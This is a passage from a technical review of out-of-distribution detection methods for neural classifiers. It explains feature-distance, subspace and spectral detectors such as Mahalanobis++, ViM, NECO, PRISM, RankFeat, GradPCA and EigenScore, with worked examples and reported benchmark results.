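*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every feature vector to length one and measures the Euclidean distance from a new input to its k-th nearest training example, without assuming any shape for the feature distribution. A large distance indicates an OOD input. The squared distance between vectors of length one is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so the detector in effect compares directions.

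The nearest-neighbour detector needs far more storage than the Mahalanobis detector. With ImageNet's more than one million training images and a network with 1,024 features, it stores over a billion numbers and searches them for every input, although it needs no labels. The Mahalanobis detector stores 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix, about two million numbers. The relative version adds about one million for the second mean and covariance.

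With enough training points, nearest neighbours would account for the spread in each direction without a covariance matrix. In the two-feature example, (2, 0) would have close neighbours and (0, 2) would not. With a thousand features, even a million points are sparse, which may be why the method does relatively better on small problems. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports that the nearest-neighbour method had the highest AUROC of 17 detectors on CIFAR-10, at 0.918. On ImageNet it reached 0.834, compared with 0.878 for the best earlier Mahalanobis variant.

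All these records become outdated when the network changes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 a few classes at a time. They updated the Mahalanobis statistics with each new group of classes but did not recompute those of the earlier groups, whose features had shifted. In almost every setting, the Mahalanobis detector did much worse than MSP, maximum logit, energy and entropy, which use no stored statistics.

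### Why the distance fails on some networks

The Mahalanobis detector can do well on one network and badly on another that classifies just as accurately. Müller and Hein compare two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of OOD images checked to contain no ImageNet classes. The detector's FPR95 was 31.3% on a ViT-B/16 with 84.5% accuracy, trained with a carefully chosen mix of data augmentation and regularization ("augreg"), and 58.2% on a SwinV2-B with 87.1% accuracy.

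They trace the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features of a class were Gaussian, their lengths would hardly vary, because a squared length is the sum of about a thousand terms whose random variations largely cancel. For 1,024 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the typical length is 32 and the standard deviation is only about 0.7. The features of the augreg network roughly fit the Gaussian model. On SwinV2-B, the lengths vary far more, both within and between classes.

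A shared covariance matrix can misjudge distances when classes differ in spread. Suppose that, along some direction, one class has a variance of 1 and another, equally large class has a variance of 25. The shared variance is 13. An input 4 units from the mean of the first class is four of that class's standard deviations away, but its squared distance under the shared variance is only 16/13, or about 1.2, so the detector accepts it as a typical member of the class.

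On SwinV2-B, inputs with longer feature vectors got larger distances, whether they were ID or OOD. Many OOD images had short vectors and were therefore misclassified as ID. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the OOD vectors and got worse when they shortened them.

Very simple images are a clear case of this failure. A plain black image activates few units, so its feature vector is short and the detector classifies it as in-distribution. *In or Out?* (2023) introduced 17 such tests with noise and other synthetic images, which should be easy to detect. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis detector failed 10 of the 17 on SwinV2, 5 on ConvNeXtV2 and 14 on a ViT pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions.

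Mahalanobis++ fixes this by dividing each feature vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances. The detector then failed none of the 17 tests on any of the three networks. On NINCO, FPR95 for SwinV2-B fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, matching the augreg network's rate without scaling.

Scaling also makes the shared covariance fit better. Müller and Hein measured how much the spread of individual classes deviates from the shared spread. With scaling, the deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.12 on SwinV2-B but stayed at 0.05 on the augreg network. Scaling slightly worsened detection on the augreg network, raising the average FPR95 over five OOD data sets from 25.7% to 28.3%, probably because the lengths carried some useful information. But it helped on 41 of the 44 networks they tested.

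Li and colleagues show that a more accurate model of the ID features does not always make a better detector. They took the Gaussian model for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. As they did so, the model fitted the ID features less and less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily rose.

They explain this with a one-dimensional example in which ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct model of the ID data is centred at 0, so it gives an ID input at −2 the same OOD score as an OOD input at 2. Its AUROC is 0.86. Moving the centre far to the left makes the model a very poor fit to the ID data, but it then ranks every input by how far to the right it lies. This is the best possible ranking here, with an AUROC of 0.92.

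The best centre depends on where the OOD inputs are, which we can't learn from the ID data. If the OOD inputs had a mean of −2, moving the centre to the left would be the worst choice. Scaling features to length one probably helps because it removes the error caused by dependence on length, and the better Gaussian fit may be partly a side effect.

### The distances to the other classes

The methods so far ignore most of the class distances they compute. Kim and Yoon noticed that an ID image is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, whereas for an OOD image the nearest class stands out less. Their detector, MahaVar, adds the variance of the distances across classes to the Mahalanobis++ score:

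S(x) = −min_c d_c(x) + α · Var_c[d_c(x)]

A high score indicates an ID input. Suppose there are four classes, and an ID image has distances of 2, 10, 10 and 10, while an OOD image has distances of 2, 6, 6 and 6. The smallest distance is 2 for both, so Mahalanobis++ can't separate them. The variance of the distances is 12 for the ID image and 3 for the OOD image, which gives scores of −1.4 and −1.85 with α = 0.05.

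Kim and Yoon explain the pattern by neural collapse, which tends to occur when classifiers are trained for a long time. The features of each class contract towards their mean, and the class means become equally distant from one another. Other detectors, including NCI and fDBD, also use the geometry of classes and decision boundaries.

Kim and Yoon prove that ID inputs have higher variance than OOD inputs if the class means are equally spaced, ID features stay close to their means, and the OOD input's features point in a direction unlike any class mean. The last condition is strict because, with 1,000 classes, the direction must be within two degrees of perpendicular to every class mean. An airplane that shares features with cats would not meet it, so the proof does not cover the most dangerous inputs. A second proof drops this condition but assumes that ID features vary only within the space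 spanned by the class means, which Kim and Yoon describe as an idealized limit.

Averaged over three ImageNet networks, MahaVar modestly raised AUROC from 0.878 to 0.886 and lowered FPR95 from 47.4% to 44.7%. The variance alone was a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.599. Researchers have to tune α on sample OOD images. On a ResNet-50, raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 0.928 to 0.893. But a ratio-based variant without α did slightly better than the tuned version on that network, so tuning does not explain the gain.

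The geometry also implies that MahaVar should help less when the feature space has too few dimensions for all the class means to be equally far apart. Three points can be equally far apart in a plane, but four need a third dimension, and 1,000 class means need at least 999 dimensions. ResNet-50 and Swin-B have enough features, and MahaVar raised their AUROC by about 0.012. ViT-B has only 768 features, and its AUROC rose by 0.003.

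### Directions outside the main subspace

The training features of a typical network vary strongly along some directions and hardly at all along others. The directions of strong variation span a subspace called the principal space. If an input's feature vector has a large component outside this space, its features combine in a way that is rare in the training data.

*ViM* (virtual-logit matching, 2022) combines this component with the logits. It first shifts the origin of the feature space so that the logits need no added constants. It then removes the part of the feature vector that lies in the principal space and measures the length of the rest, the residual. *In or Out?* follows *ViM*'s recommendation of a 1,000-dimensional principal space for networks with 2,048 or more features.

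ViM then multiplies the length of the residual by a constant α, which is the average maximum logit of the training images divided by their average residual length. This puts the product on the same scale as the logits. ViM appends the product to the real logits as the logit of an extra class and applies softmax. The probability of the extra class is the OOD score.

Suppose the average maximum logit is 6 and the average residual length is 2, so α = 3. An input with classifier logits (6, 1, 1) and a residual of 1 gets an extra logit of 3, and its OOD score is 0.05. With the same classifier logits but a residual of 3, the extra logit is 9 and the score is 0.95.

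The formula ranks inputs in the same order as the sum of the scaled residual and the energy (with T = 1). ViM is thus an energy score with an added term for feature information that, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), is lost in the projection to the logits.

NECO, which Ammar and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds on neural collapse. It divides the length of the feature vector's projection onto the principal space by the length of the whole vector. A low ratio indicates an OOD input. If the projection has length 3 and the residual has length 4, the whole vector has length 5 and the ratio is 0.6. Doubling the vector doubles the residual but leaves the ratio unchanged, so the ratio is unaffected by the differences in length that cause problems for the Mahalanobis distance. In practice, NECO usually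 multiplies the ratio by the maximum logit, which restores some dependence on length.

The table shows FPR95 in per cent for three ImageNet networks, averaged over five OOD data sets, from the tests by Müller and Hein.

| Detector | SwinV2-B | DeiT3-B | ViT-B/16 augreg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 35.5 | 54.7 | 33.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.0 | 40.2 | 54.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 41.6 | 39.8 | 25.7 |
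| Relative Mahalanobis | 36.9 | 37.9 | 30.8 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 26.7 | 32.5 | 28.3 |
| ViM | 35.7 | 41.1 | 26.9 |
| NECO | 28.9 | 46.4 | 32.4 |

NECO beats ViM on SwinV2-B and loses to it on the other two networks. ViM is meant to improve on energy, but on SwinV2-B their averages are about the same. ViM's residual lowers FPR95 from energy's 13.9% to 1.7% on iNaturalist, but raises it from 47.8% to 75.7% on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set.

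Li and colleagues tested more directly whether features and logits compensate for each other's failures. They built a hybrid by adding rescaled Mahalanobis and MSP scores. On textures, the hybrid beat both individual scores for some networks, so the two sometimes fail on different inputs. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, it had no clear advantage over the individual scores. ViM did not consistently beat MSP and the Mahalanobis distance either.

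A hybrid can't distinguish an OOD input from an ID input with the same features, because the logits are computed from the features and will also match. Adding the two scores also keeps the false alarms of each. ViM can still be a good choice for a particular network, but this has to be tested on that network with relevant OOD inputs.

### Using several layers

The features just before the logits may lack details that do not help to separate the classes, because any earlier layer could have removed them. The effects of an unfamiliar microscope or camera might therefore be clearest in the early layers. Lee and colleagues combined distances from several layers, but they chose the weights using validation data, and the best weights depend on which OOD images those data contain.

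Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) show this dependence in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*. When they fitted the layer weights on OOD images for different tasks, early layers got the most weight for a set of microscope images, middle layers for videos of surgery and late layers for ImageNet. Even two near-OOD sets for ImageNet produced different weights. The weighted detector had an AUROC of 0.984 on medical images and only 0.544 on ImageNet.

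Their own detector, PRISM, combines the layers before computing any distance. It averages each chosen layer's activations over the image, scales each average to length one and concatenates the results into one vector. It then finds the 512 directions in which these vectors vary most across the ID training data. The suspicion score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class within those directions, multiplied by the squared length of the residual. PRISM needs no OOD images and uses the same settings for every task.

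PRISM's AUROC averaged 0.939 over natural, medical and industrial images, compared with 0.891 for Mahalanobis++, the best of 22 other detectors. The gain was largest on medical images (0.949 compared with 0.841) and almost zero on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 (0.900 compared with 0.899). The early layers apparently add most when the OOD images differ in how they were made, and add little when they differ in what they show. PRISM increased the total running time by less than 1% for batches of 16 or more images.

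PRISM's score is the product of a distance and a residual, and how much each contributes depends on the task. On ImageNet, the distance alone had an AUROC of 0.899 and the residual alone 0.764. On medical images, the residual alone had an AUROC of 0.957, higher than that of the full score. The product is a compromise for users who don't know what kind of OOD input to expect, while users who do know could choose the better part.

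### What the features do not contain

Li and colleagues asked how much of the error comes from the choice of distance and how much from the features. Using four ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier for each OOD data set to tell ID features from OOD features. No real detector could do this, because the classifier learns from labelled examples of the same OOD data set it is tested on. They call it an oracle and treat its AUROC on held-out images as the best any feature-based method could achieve.

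Even the oracle could not clearly separate the harder OOD sets from ImageNet. Li and colleagues conclude that some unfamiliar objects have the same features as familiar ones, and they think this part of the error cannot be removed without changing the network.

The oracle is not a strict limit, however, because it is a linear classifier and can separate two groups only with a flat boundary. If ID features formed a tight ball with OOD features all around it, the oracle would do no better than guessing, while distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. With hundreds or thousands of features, a linear boundary is usually powerful, so the oracle is a reasonable estimate of the limit, though some inputs it confuses may still be separable.

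Li and colleagues showed the problem without relying on the oracle in a small experiment, training a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and using dogs as the OOD data. The network classified 95% of the ID test images correctly, which required features that separate animals from vehicles but none that separate cats from dogs. In a plot of the two main directions in feature space, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

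Three classes are an extreme case, because a network that has to tell 1,000 classes apart, many of them dog breeds, needs far more detailed features. The experiment therefore shows what can go wrong, and the oracle gives a better idea of how often this happens on larger networks.

The other part of the error comes from features that contain the difference between ID and OOD inputs along with much other information. To measure this part, Li and colleagues found the main directions of the combined ID and OOD features and kept the strongest 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever number gave the highest AUROC. Using only these directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. For the two vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap to the oracle.

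The useful directions were different for each OOD data set, and no single choice worked for all three of ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist. With a small vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it considerably worse on the other two.

When a detector uses only ID data, its designer has to guess which directions will matter. The relative Mahalanobis distance discounts directions in which the classes do not differ, while ViM gives extra weight to directions in which the training data hardly vary. These can be largely the same directions, so the two methods rest on nearly opposite guesses. On ImageNet-OOD, neither improved noticeably on the plain Mahalanobis distance for the vision transformers, and both fell well short of the version with hand-picked directions. PRISM's results fit this explanation, since its residual was the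 better component on medical images and the worse one on ImageNet.

Larger networks reduce both kinds of error, though slowly. Even with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the largest network tested, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, and the best real detector's was well below the oracle's.

Some apparent progress also comes from pretraining on the test classes. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection on which many strong classifiers are pretrained. Li and colleagues found that the AUROC of MSP rose sharply for these classifiers, although their accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. Because the classifiers had already learned from the supposedly unfamiliar classes, a high score on this test is weak evidence of how they would respond to classes they had never seen.

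## Detection from singular values and eigenvalues

ViM, NECO and PRISM all start by finding the directions in which the training features vary most. These directions are eigenvectors of the features' covariance matrix, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. Spectral detectors also use eigenvalues, or the closely related singular values, but they compute them from other matrices. Depending on the method, these hold one image's activations, a layer's weights, gradients or the links in a molecule.

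### The strengths of the patterns in a matrix

Suppose a layer has two channels, each of which responds to one kind of visual detail at three positions in an image. The layer's activations form a matrix X with one row per channel and one column per position. Let the rows be (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 2).

This matrix is the sum of two patterns, each of the form s·uvᵀ, where u lists the channel weights, v lists the position weights and s is the strength. In the stronger pattern, the first channel responds at the first two positions in the ratio 3 to 4, with u = (1, 0), v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and s = 5. In the weaker one, the second channel responds at the third position, with u = (0, 1), v = (0, 0, 1) and s = 2. In both patterns, u and v are unit vectors, so s alone measures the strength.

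The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each pattern is a column vector times a row vector, both of length 1, multiplied by the pattern's strength, which is called a singular value. The column vectors of different patterns are perpendicular to each other, and so are the row vectors.

Only square matrices have eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which its length changes. Multiplying X by its transpose gives a square matrix, XXᵀ, whose eigenvalues are the squares of X's singular values, here 25 and 4. They add up to 29, which is also the sum of the squared entries of X, so the strongest pattern accounts for 25/29, or 86%, of the total.

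### RankFeat: removing one image's strongest pattern

In *RankFeat* (2022), Song, Sebe and Wang compared the late-layer activations of ImageNet photos with those of OOD images. The largest singular value tended to be much larger for the OOD images, while the next few were about the same for both. When they removed the component corresponding to the largest singular value, the predicted class changed for most OOD images but stayed the same for most ID images. They concluded that this component may be largely responsible for overconfidence on OOD images.

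RankFeat turns the observation into a detector in four steps:

1. It takes one image's feature map from a late layer and reshapes it into a matrix X, with a row for each channel and a column for each position. A map with 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid becomes a 2,048 × 49 matrix.
2. It finds the largest singular value s₁, with its channel weights u₁ and position weights v₁.
3. It subtracts this pattern: X′ = X − s₁u₁v₁ᵀ.
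4. It runs the rest of the network on X′ and computes the energy from the new logits. Low energy indicates an ID image, as usual.

Unlike ReAct, RankFeat needs no training data. It also never uses s₁ itself as a score.

Song and colleagues explain the method with an upper bound on the negative energy, which is high for ID images:

score < (Σᵢ sᵢ − s₁) · ‖W‖∞ / n + ‖b‖∞ + log Q

Here n is the number of positions, Q is the number of classes, and W and b are the weights and constants of the last layer. ‖W‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute weights for any class, and ‖b‖∞ is the largest absolute constant. Under the bound, each remaining pattern can raise a logit only in proportion to its singular value. The bound divides by n because each channel is averaged over all positions. However, this averaging justifies dividing only by √n, because a pattern with singular value s spread evenly over the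 positions has an average of s/√n. Dividing by √n instead doesn't change how the bound depends on the singular values.

Suppose an ID image has singular values of 10, 5 and 4, and an OOD image has 20, 5 and 4. These add up to 19 and 29, so the OOD image can reach a higher score. Subtracting the largest singular value leaves a sum of 9 for both, so the OOD image's upper limit is no longer higher than the ID image's, but it is not lower either.

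The bound therefore explains why OOD scores can fall further, but not why ID scores end up higher. ID scores end up higher only if the remaining patterns of an ID image support its class more strongly than those of an OOD image support any class. The stable predictions on ID images suggest that they do. Song and colleagues offer the bound as an aid to understanding, not as a guarantee.

RankFeat can use power iteration to find the strongest pattern without a full SVD. Power iteration starts with random position weights, multiplies them by X to get channel weights, and multiplies those by Xᵀ to get new position weights. It then repeats these steps, rescaling the weights to length one each time. Each round scales every pattern in proportion to the square of its singular value. With singular values of 10, 5 and 4, the second pattern shrinks by a factor of (10/5)² = 4 per round relative to the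 strongest. With 20, 5 and 4, the factor is 16.

Twenty rounds cut the processing time from 18.0 to 9.2 milliseconds per image, close to ReAct's 8.8. The average FPR95 rose only slightly, from 39.69% to 39.75%.

RankFeat did much better than earlier methods in its original ImageNet test. Song and colleagues used a ResNetv2-101 and four OOD sets: plant photos from iNaturalist, two sets of scenes, and textures. RankFeat's FPR95 averaged 36.80%. The best earlier method, GradNorm, which measures the size of gradients, averaged 54.70%, and the ordinary energy score averaged 71.03%. RankFeat's AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.867 for GradNorm.

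These RankFeat figures come from a version that removes the strongest pattern at each of the last two blocks of the network separately and averages the two sets of logits. The version that uses only the last block had an average FPR95 of 39.69%, but on iNaturalist its AUROC was 0.815, below the energy score's 0.885.

Removing more than the strongest pattern made detection worse. The average FPR95 rose to 57.9% without the two strongest patterns and to 61.9% without the three strongest, which fits the observation that only the largest singular value differs much between ID and OOD images. Keeping only the strongest pattern gave 58.5%, which is still better than the energy score on the full features. The pattern that RankFeat discards therefore also contains information that helps separate ID from OOD images.

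### SNoJoE: limiting the weights during training

*Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses singular values while training the network. Its method, SNoJoE, is for classifiers that can give an image several labels, such as "person" and "dog". Training divides each weight matrix in the first nine layers by its largest singular value. That value is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch the difference between two inputs, so the divided matrix can't enlarge any difference.

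Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value is meant to keep unlike images apart in the feature space. Each block of a ResNet adds a correction to its input. If the correction changes by at most α times as much as the input does, the block multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. With α = 0.5, three blocks multiply it by between 0.125 and 3.375, so different inputs cannot end up with identical features. But the division ensures only that α is at most 1, and at α = 1 the lower limit is zero, so different inputs can have identical features.

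At test time, SNoJoE uses only the logits. It adds up an energy term for each label:

S(x) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(zᵢ))

A low sum indicates an OOD image. For example, logits of (4, 3, −5) give 7.1 and logits of (4, −5, −5) give 4.0, although the maximum logit is 4 in both cases. Unlike the maximum, the sum includes the evidence for a second label.

Mei and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 on PASCAL-VOC, a set of photos with 20 kinds of labelled objects. With 20 other ImageNet classes as the OOD data, SNoJoE had an FPR95 of 28.5%, compared with 32.0% for JointEnergy, an earlier detector that uses the same sum. With textures as the OOD data, the figures were 5.0% and 10.9%.

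When Mei and colleagues trained their network without the normalization, FPR95 on textures was already 6.2%, so most of the gain there did not come from singular values. The normalization helped more on the ImageNet classes, where FPR95 without it was 31.4%, although AUROC rose only from 0.934 to 0.935. Normalizing seven layers instead of nine raised FPR95 on these classes to 48.2%. The method is therefore sensitive to how many layers are normalized, which the theory does not determine. It also requires control over training, so it is not a post-hoc detector.

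### SpecGap: the structure of a graph

Some networks classify graphs, which consist of nodes and the links between them. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are links. The Laplacian of a graph is a square matrix with a row and a column for each node. Its diagonal lists how many neighbours each node has, and every other entry is −1 if the two nodes are linked and 0 if not.

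Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) found in *SpectralGap* that the gap between the two largest Laplacian eigenvalues is often larger or more variable for OOD graphs. The gap depends on how the nodes are linked. If the nodes are three atoms in a chain, the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3, and the gap is 2. Linking the two ends to form a ring changes the eigenvalues to 0, 3 and 3, and the gap to 0.

Their method, SpecGap, uses the gap to alter the network's features:

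X′ = X − (λₙ − λₙ₋₁) · uₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁ᵀ, where vₙ₋₁ = Xᵀuₙ₋₁

λₙ and λₙ₋₁ are the largest and second-largest eigenvalues, and uₙ₋₁ is the eigenvector of the second-largest. The formula resembles RankFeat's, but uₙ₋₁ comes from the links in the graph, whereas RankFeat's u₁ comes from the activations. The subtraction multiplies the features' component along uₙ₋₁ by 1 minus the gap. A gap of 1 removes the component, a gap of 0 leaves it alone, and a gap of 2, as in the chain, reverses its sign.

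SpecGap then uses another detector to score the altered features. One choice is the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the space is around an input and around its neighbours. This detector may need to store training data, although SpecGap does not. The two eigenvalues are quick to compute because most entries of a Laplacian are zero, and the time grows with the number of links.

Gu and colleagues tested four networks with two scores each on five pairs of ID and OOD data sets. AUROC rose in all 40 cases. The most striking rise was from 0.750 to 0.986 on a pair of molecule data sets, where FPR95 also fell from 47.5% to 12.7%. FPR95 got worse in two cases, in one of them from 65.0% to 76.1%.

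Some of the gains look larger than they are because the original detector had an AUROC below 0.5 in 13 of the 40 cases, meaning it tended to rank ID graphs as more suspicious than OOD graphs. Flipping the sign of the score would improve such a detector. In one case, this would have raised the AUROC from 0.308 to 0.692, while SpecGap raised it to 0.723.

### GradPCA: main directions of the gradients

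For a given input, the gradient lists how much an output of the network would change if each weight changed slightly. In a well-trained classifier, gradients tend to be similar within a class and have little in common across classes. ID gradients therefore lie close to a space with only about as many dimensions as there are classes. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) propose GradPCA, a detector that flags inputs whose gradients point out of this space.

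To find the space, GradPCA averages the gradients of each class in the training set, subtracts the overall mean and computes the main directions of the results. It does this with the matrix of inner products between the class averages, which is only 100 × 100 for 100 classes, while a covariance matrix for a million weights would have a trillion entries. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and the eigenvectors of the large one can be calculated from those of the small one. By default, GradPCA keeps enough directions to cover 99% of the variance.

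For a new input, GradPCA divides the length of the gradient's projection onto these directions by the length of the whole gradient. NECO computes the same kind of ratio from the features, and in both methods a low ratio indicates an OOD input.

Seleznova and colleagues also prove that such a detector can sometimes be certain. If ID gradients never have a component in some direction, an input whose gradient does have one must be OOD, provided the gradient changes continuously around that input. A real detector has only an estimate of the ID covariance matrix. If the estimate is wrong by at most ε and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the true matrix is λ, the guarantee applies when the squared ratio is below

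1 − 2ε / (λ − ε)

With λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.78. When ε reaches a third of λ, the limit falls to zero and the guarantee no longer covers any input. In practice ε is unknown. The guarantee also holds in only one direction, because an OOD input can have a gradient that lies entirely within the ID space.

A related theorem shows that this kind of detection can't work when ID inputs span every available direction, because no input can then point outside them. The method therefore doesn't suit logits, because training gives each class its own direction in logit space and the ID logits span the whole space. Gradients have far more dimensions than there are classes, which leaves room for an OOD gradient to point outside the ID directions.

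GradPCA's main strength in the experiments was consistency. On an ImageNet classifier pretrained on a larger collection, its AUROC averaged 0.821 over four OOD sets, compared with 0.788 for the best competing method. However, that method had a lower FPR95 (56.1%) than GradPCA (66.2%). On a similar classifier trained only on ImageNet, GradPCA's AUROC was 0.902 and the best method's was 0.917.

Other detectors varied much more between these two networks. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.747 on the pretrained network and 0.436 on the other, while energy had 0.676 and 0.839, respectively. Seleznova and colleagues attribute such differences to pretraining, which they think gives features a more regular geometry but suppresses the unusual behaviour that confidence scores detect.

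GradPCA needs class labels and stores up to one gradient per class. Each gradient has one number per chosen weight, so the default version uses only the last hidden layer. GradPCA must also compute a gradient for every test input, but it processed more than 100 images per second on ImageNet.

### Vendi Novelty Scores: an input's effect on diversity

The Vendi Score measures how many different items a collection effectively contains. It uses the eigenvalues λᵢ of a matrix of similarities between all pairs of items, scaled so that the eigenvalues add up to 1. One version of the score is 1/Σλᵢ². For ten identical images, one eigenvalue is 1 and the others are 0, so the score is 1. For ten images with perpendicular feature vectors, every eigenvalue is 0.1, so the score is 10.

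Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how much adding the test image to a training class would raise the diversity of that class. In a class of nine identical images, adding a tenth identical image leaves the diversity score at 1. Adding an image with perpendicular features instead changes the eigenvalues to 0.9 and 0.1 and raises the score to 1.22.

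To save time, the VNS detector keeps only each class's largest eigenvalue and the corresponding eigenvector. For a given class, the calculated rise in diversity then depends only on the angle between this eigenvector and the image's features. In a compact class, the eigenvector points roughly towards the class mean, because the method does not subtract the mean first. VNS is therefore similar to a representation-based detector that compares directions.

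VNS also uses the classifier's output. It sums the increases in diversity for the most likely classes, giving more weight to the more probable ones. It can then subtract a similar term for the whole training set, as the relative Mahalanobis distance does.

Averaged over three ImageNet networks, VNS had an AUROC of 0.885 and an FPR95 of 39.0%. The next-best detector, the relative Mahalanobis distance with scaled features, had an AUROC of 0.868 and an FPR95 of 45.1%. But when Pasarkar and Dieng added similar probability weighting to the Mahalanobis detector, its AUROC rose to 0.883, so most of VNS's lead seems to come from the probability weighting rather than the eigenvalues.

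VNS has a clearer advantage in efficiency. For 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, it stores about two million numbers. With a ResNet-50, it took 0.78 milliseconds per image, including the time to run the network, compared with 0.59 for GEN and 64.7 for the Mahalanobis detector. Part of the Mahalanobis detector's extra time is avoidable, since its shared covariance matrix allows it to transform each input once instead of once per class.

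VNS also needs few training images. With 1% of ImageNet, or about 13 images per class, its AUROC was 0.890, compared with 0.886 with the full set. Its three settings need tuning, and Pasarkar and Dieng tuned them on images of random noise. They acknowledge that such images may not represent the OOD inputs a deployed system receives.

### EigenScore: a denoiser's uncertainty

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, which lets it generate new ones. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang et al., 2025) uses a diffusion model trained on ID images as a detector. A hallucination detector for language models has the same name but works differently.

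EigenScore adds random noise to the test image. Many originals could have produced the same noisy image, and the denoiser's output is approximately their average. A covariance matrix describes how the plausible originals vary around this average. Its largest eigenvalue is the variance in the direction where the model's estimate of the original is most uncertain. Shoushtari and colleagues expect the largest eigenvalues to be higher for OOD images, because the model has not learned what such images look like.

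The covariance matrix equals the variance of the added noise multiplied by the denoiser's Jacobian, which describes how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the Jacobian has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries. EigenScore avoids computing it in full by using a method related to power iteration. This method shifts the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards along a trial direction, runs the denoiser on both versions and uses the difference between the outputs as the next direction.

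EigenScore sums the largest eigenvalues, repeating the calculation with new noise and at several noise levels. At each level, it subtracts the average result for training images and divides by the standard deviation of those results. It adds these standardized values to get the suspicion score. It stores only these averages and standard deviations as training statistics, but it needs a diffusion model trained on the ID data.

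With three eigenvalues, 20 noise samples and five noise levels, each round of the iteration requires 600 runs of the denoiser. Settings that need fewer runs may work nearly as well. Reducing the noise samples from 20 to five lowered the average AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.832, and using one eigenvalue instead of three raised it to 0.840.

The theory behind the method shows that a denoiser trained on ID images makes larger errors on OOD images, on average, than an ideal denoiser for those OOD images would. It doesn't cover the comparison the detector makes, which is between OOD and ID images using a single denoiser. A smooth, simple OOD image may be easier to restore than a cluttered ID image, and so may have smaller eigenvalues. Something like this may have happened when a CIFAR-100 model was tested with photos of faces as the OOD data. The AUROC was 0.448 at the fixed settings above, so the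 faces tended to get lower OOD scores than the ID images.

Choosing the settings on validation data, instead of keeping them fixed, raised the AUROC for this pair to 0.700 and the average over 12 pairs of data sets from 0.834 to 0.869. The best earlier method averaged 0.817, so a good part of EigenScore's lead apparently depends on tuning. EigenScore did especially well at detecting CIFAR-100 images when CIFAR-10 was the ID data, with an AUROC of 0.884, while no other method in the comparison exceeded 0.618. With the roles reversed, EigenScore's AUROC was only 0.652. The 2025 version reports an improvement of up to 5% over the best baseline, but *EigenScore* as published at ICLR (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 2%.

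### Different measurements under one label

All six methods can score a single test input, but they differ in where the matrix comes from and what they do with it.

| Method | Matrix | Stored from the training data | Main extra cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankFeat | Activations of the test image | Nothing | Finding one pattern and rerunning the last layers |
| SNoJoE | Weights of the network, during training | Nothing | A sum over the logits |
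| SpecGap | Laplacian of the test graph | Nothing, apart from what the other detector needs | Two eigenvalues |
| GradPCA | Inner products of class-average gradients | Up to one gradient per class | One gradient |
| VNS | Similarities within each training class | One eigenvalue and eigenvector per class, and one pair for the whole set | One comparison per likely class |
| EigenScore | Jacobian of a denoiser at noisy copies of the test image | Two numbers per noise level | Tens to thousands of denoiser runs |

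Only EigenScore uses eigenvalues computed from the test input as its suspicion score. RankFeat removes a pattern from the features and then computes the energy score, and SpecGap uses an eigenvalue gap to set how strongly it alters the features. GradPCA and VNS compare the input with fixed directions from the training data, much as representation-based methods do.

In his review, Ettori describes three of these methods in ways that don't match the original papers. He writes that RankFeat measures the effective rank of a covariance matrix (roughly the number of directions that carry much of the variance), that SpecGap flags inputs when the gap between eigenvalues is large, and that SNoJoE tracks the singular values of activations from layer to layer.

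Ettori's descriptions fit his general account of spectral detection, in which OOD inputs produce unusually large eigenvalues in the covariance of the activations. RankFeat provides some evidence for this account, since OOD images had a larger leading singular value in their activations. SNoJoE and SpecGap provide no evidence for it, because their matrices contain weights and graph links rather than activations. To decide whether an eigenvalue is unusually large, a detector needs a baseline, such as the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues expected from pure noise.

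## Random-matrix baselines and statistical tests

Suppose the largest eigenvalue computed from a layer's activations is 2.2. Whether that is suspicious depends on what values to expect when nothing is wrong. A null model describes these expected values. It can come from theory, such as the Marchenko–Pastur law for pure noise, or from measurements on ID inputs.

### The eigenvalues of pure noise

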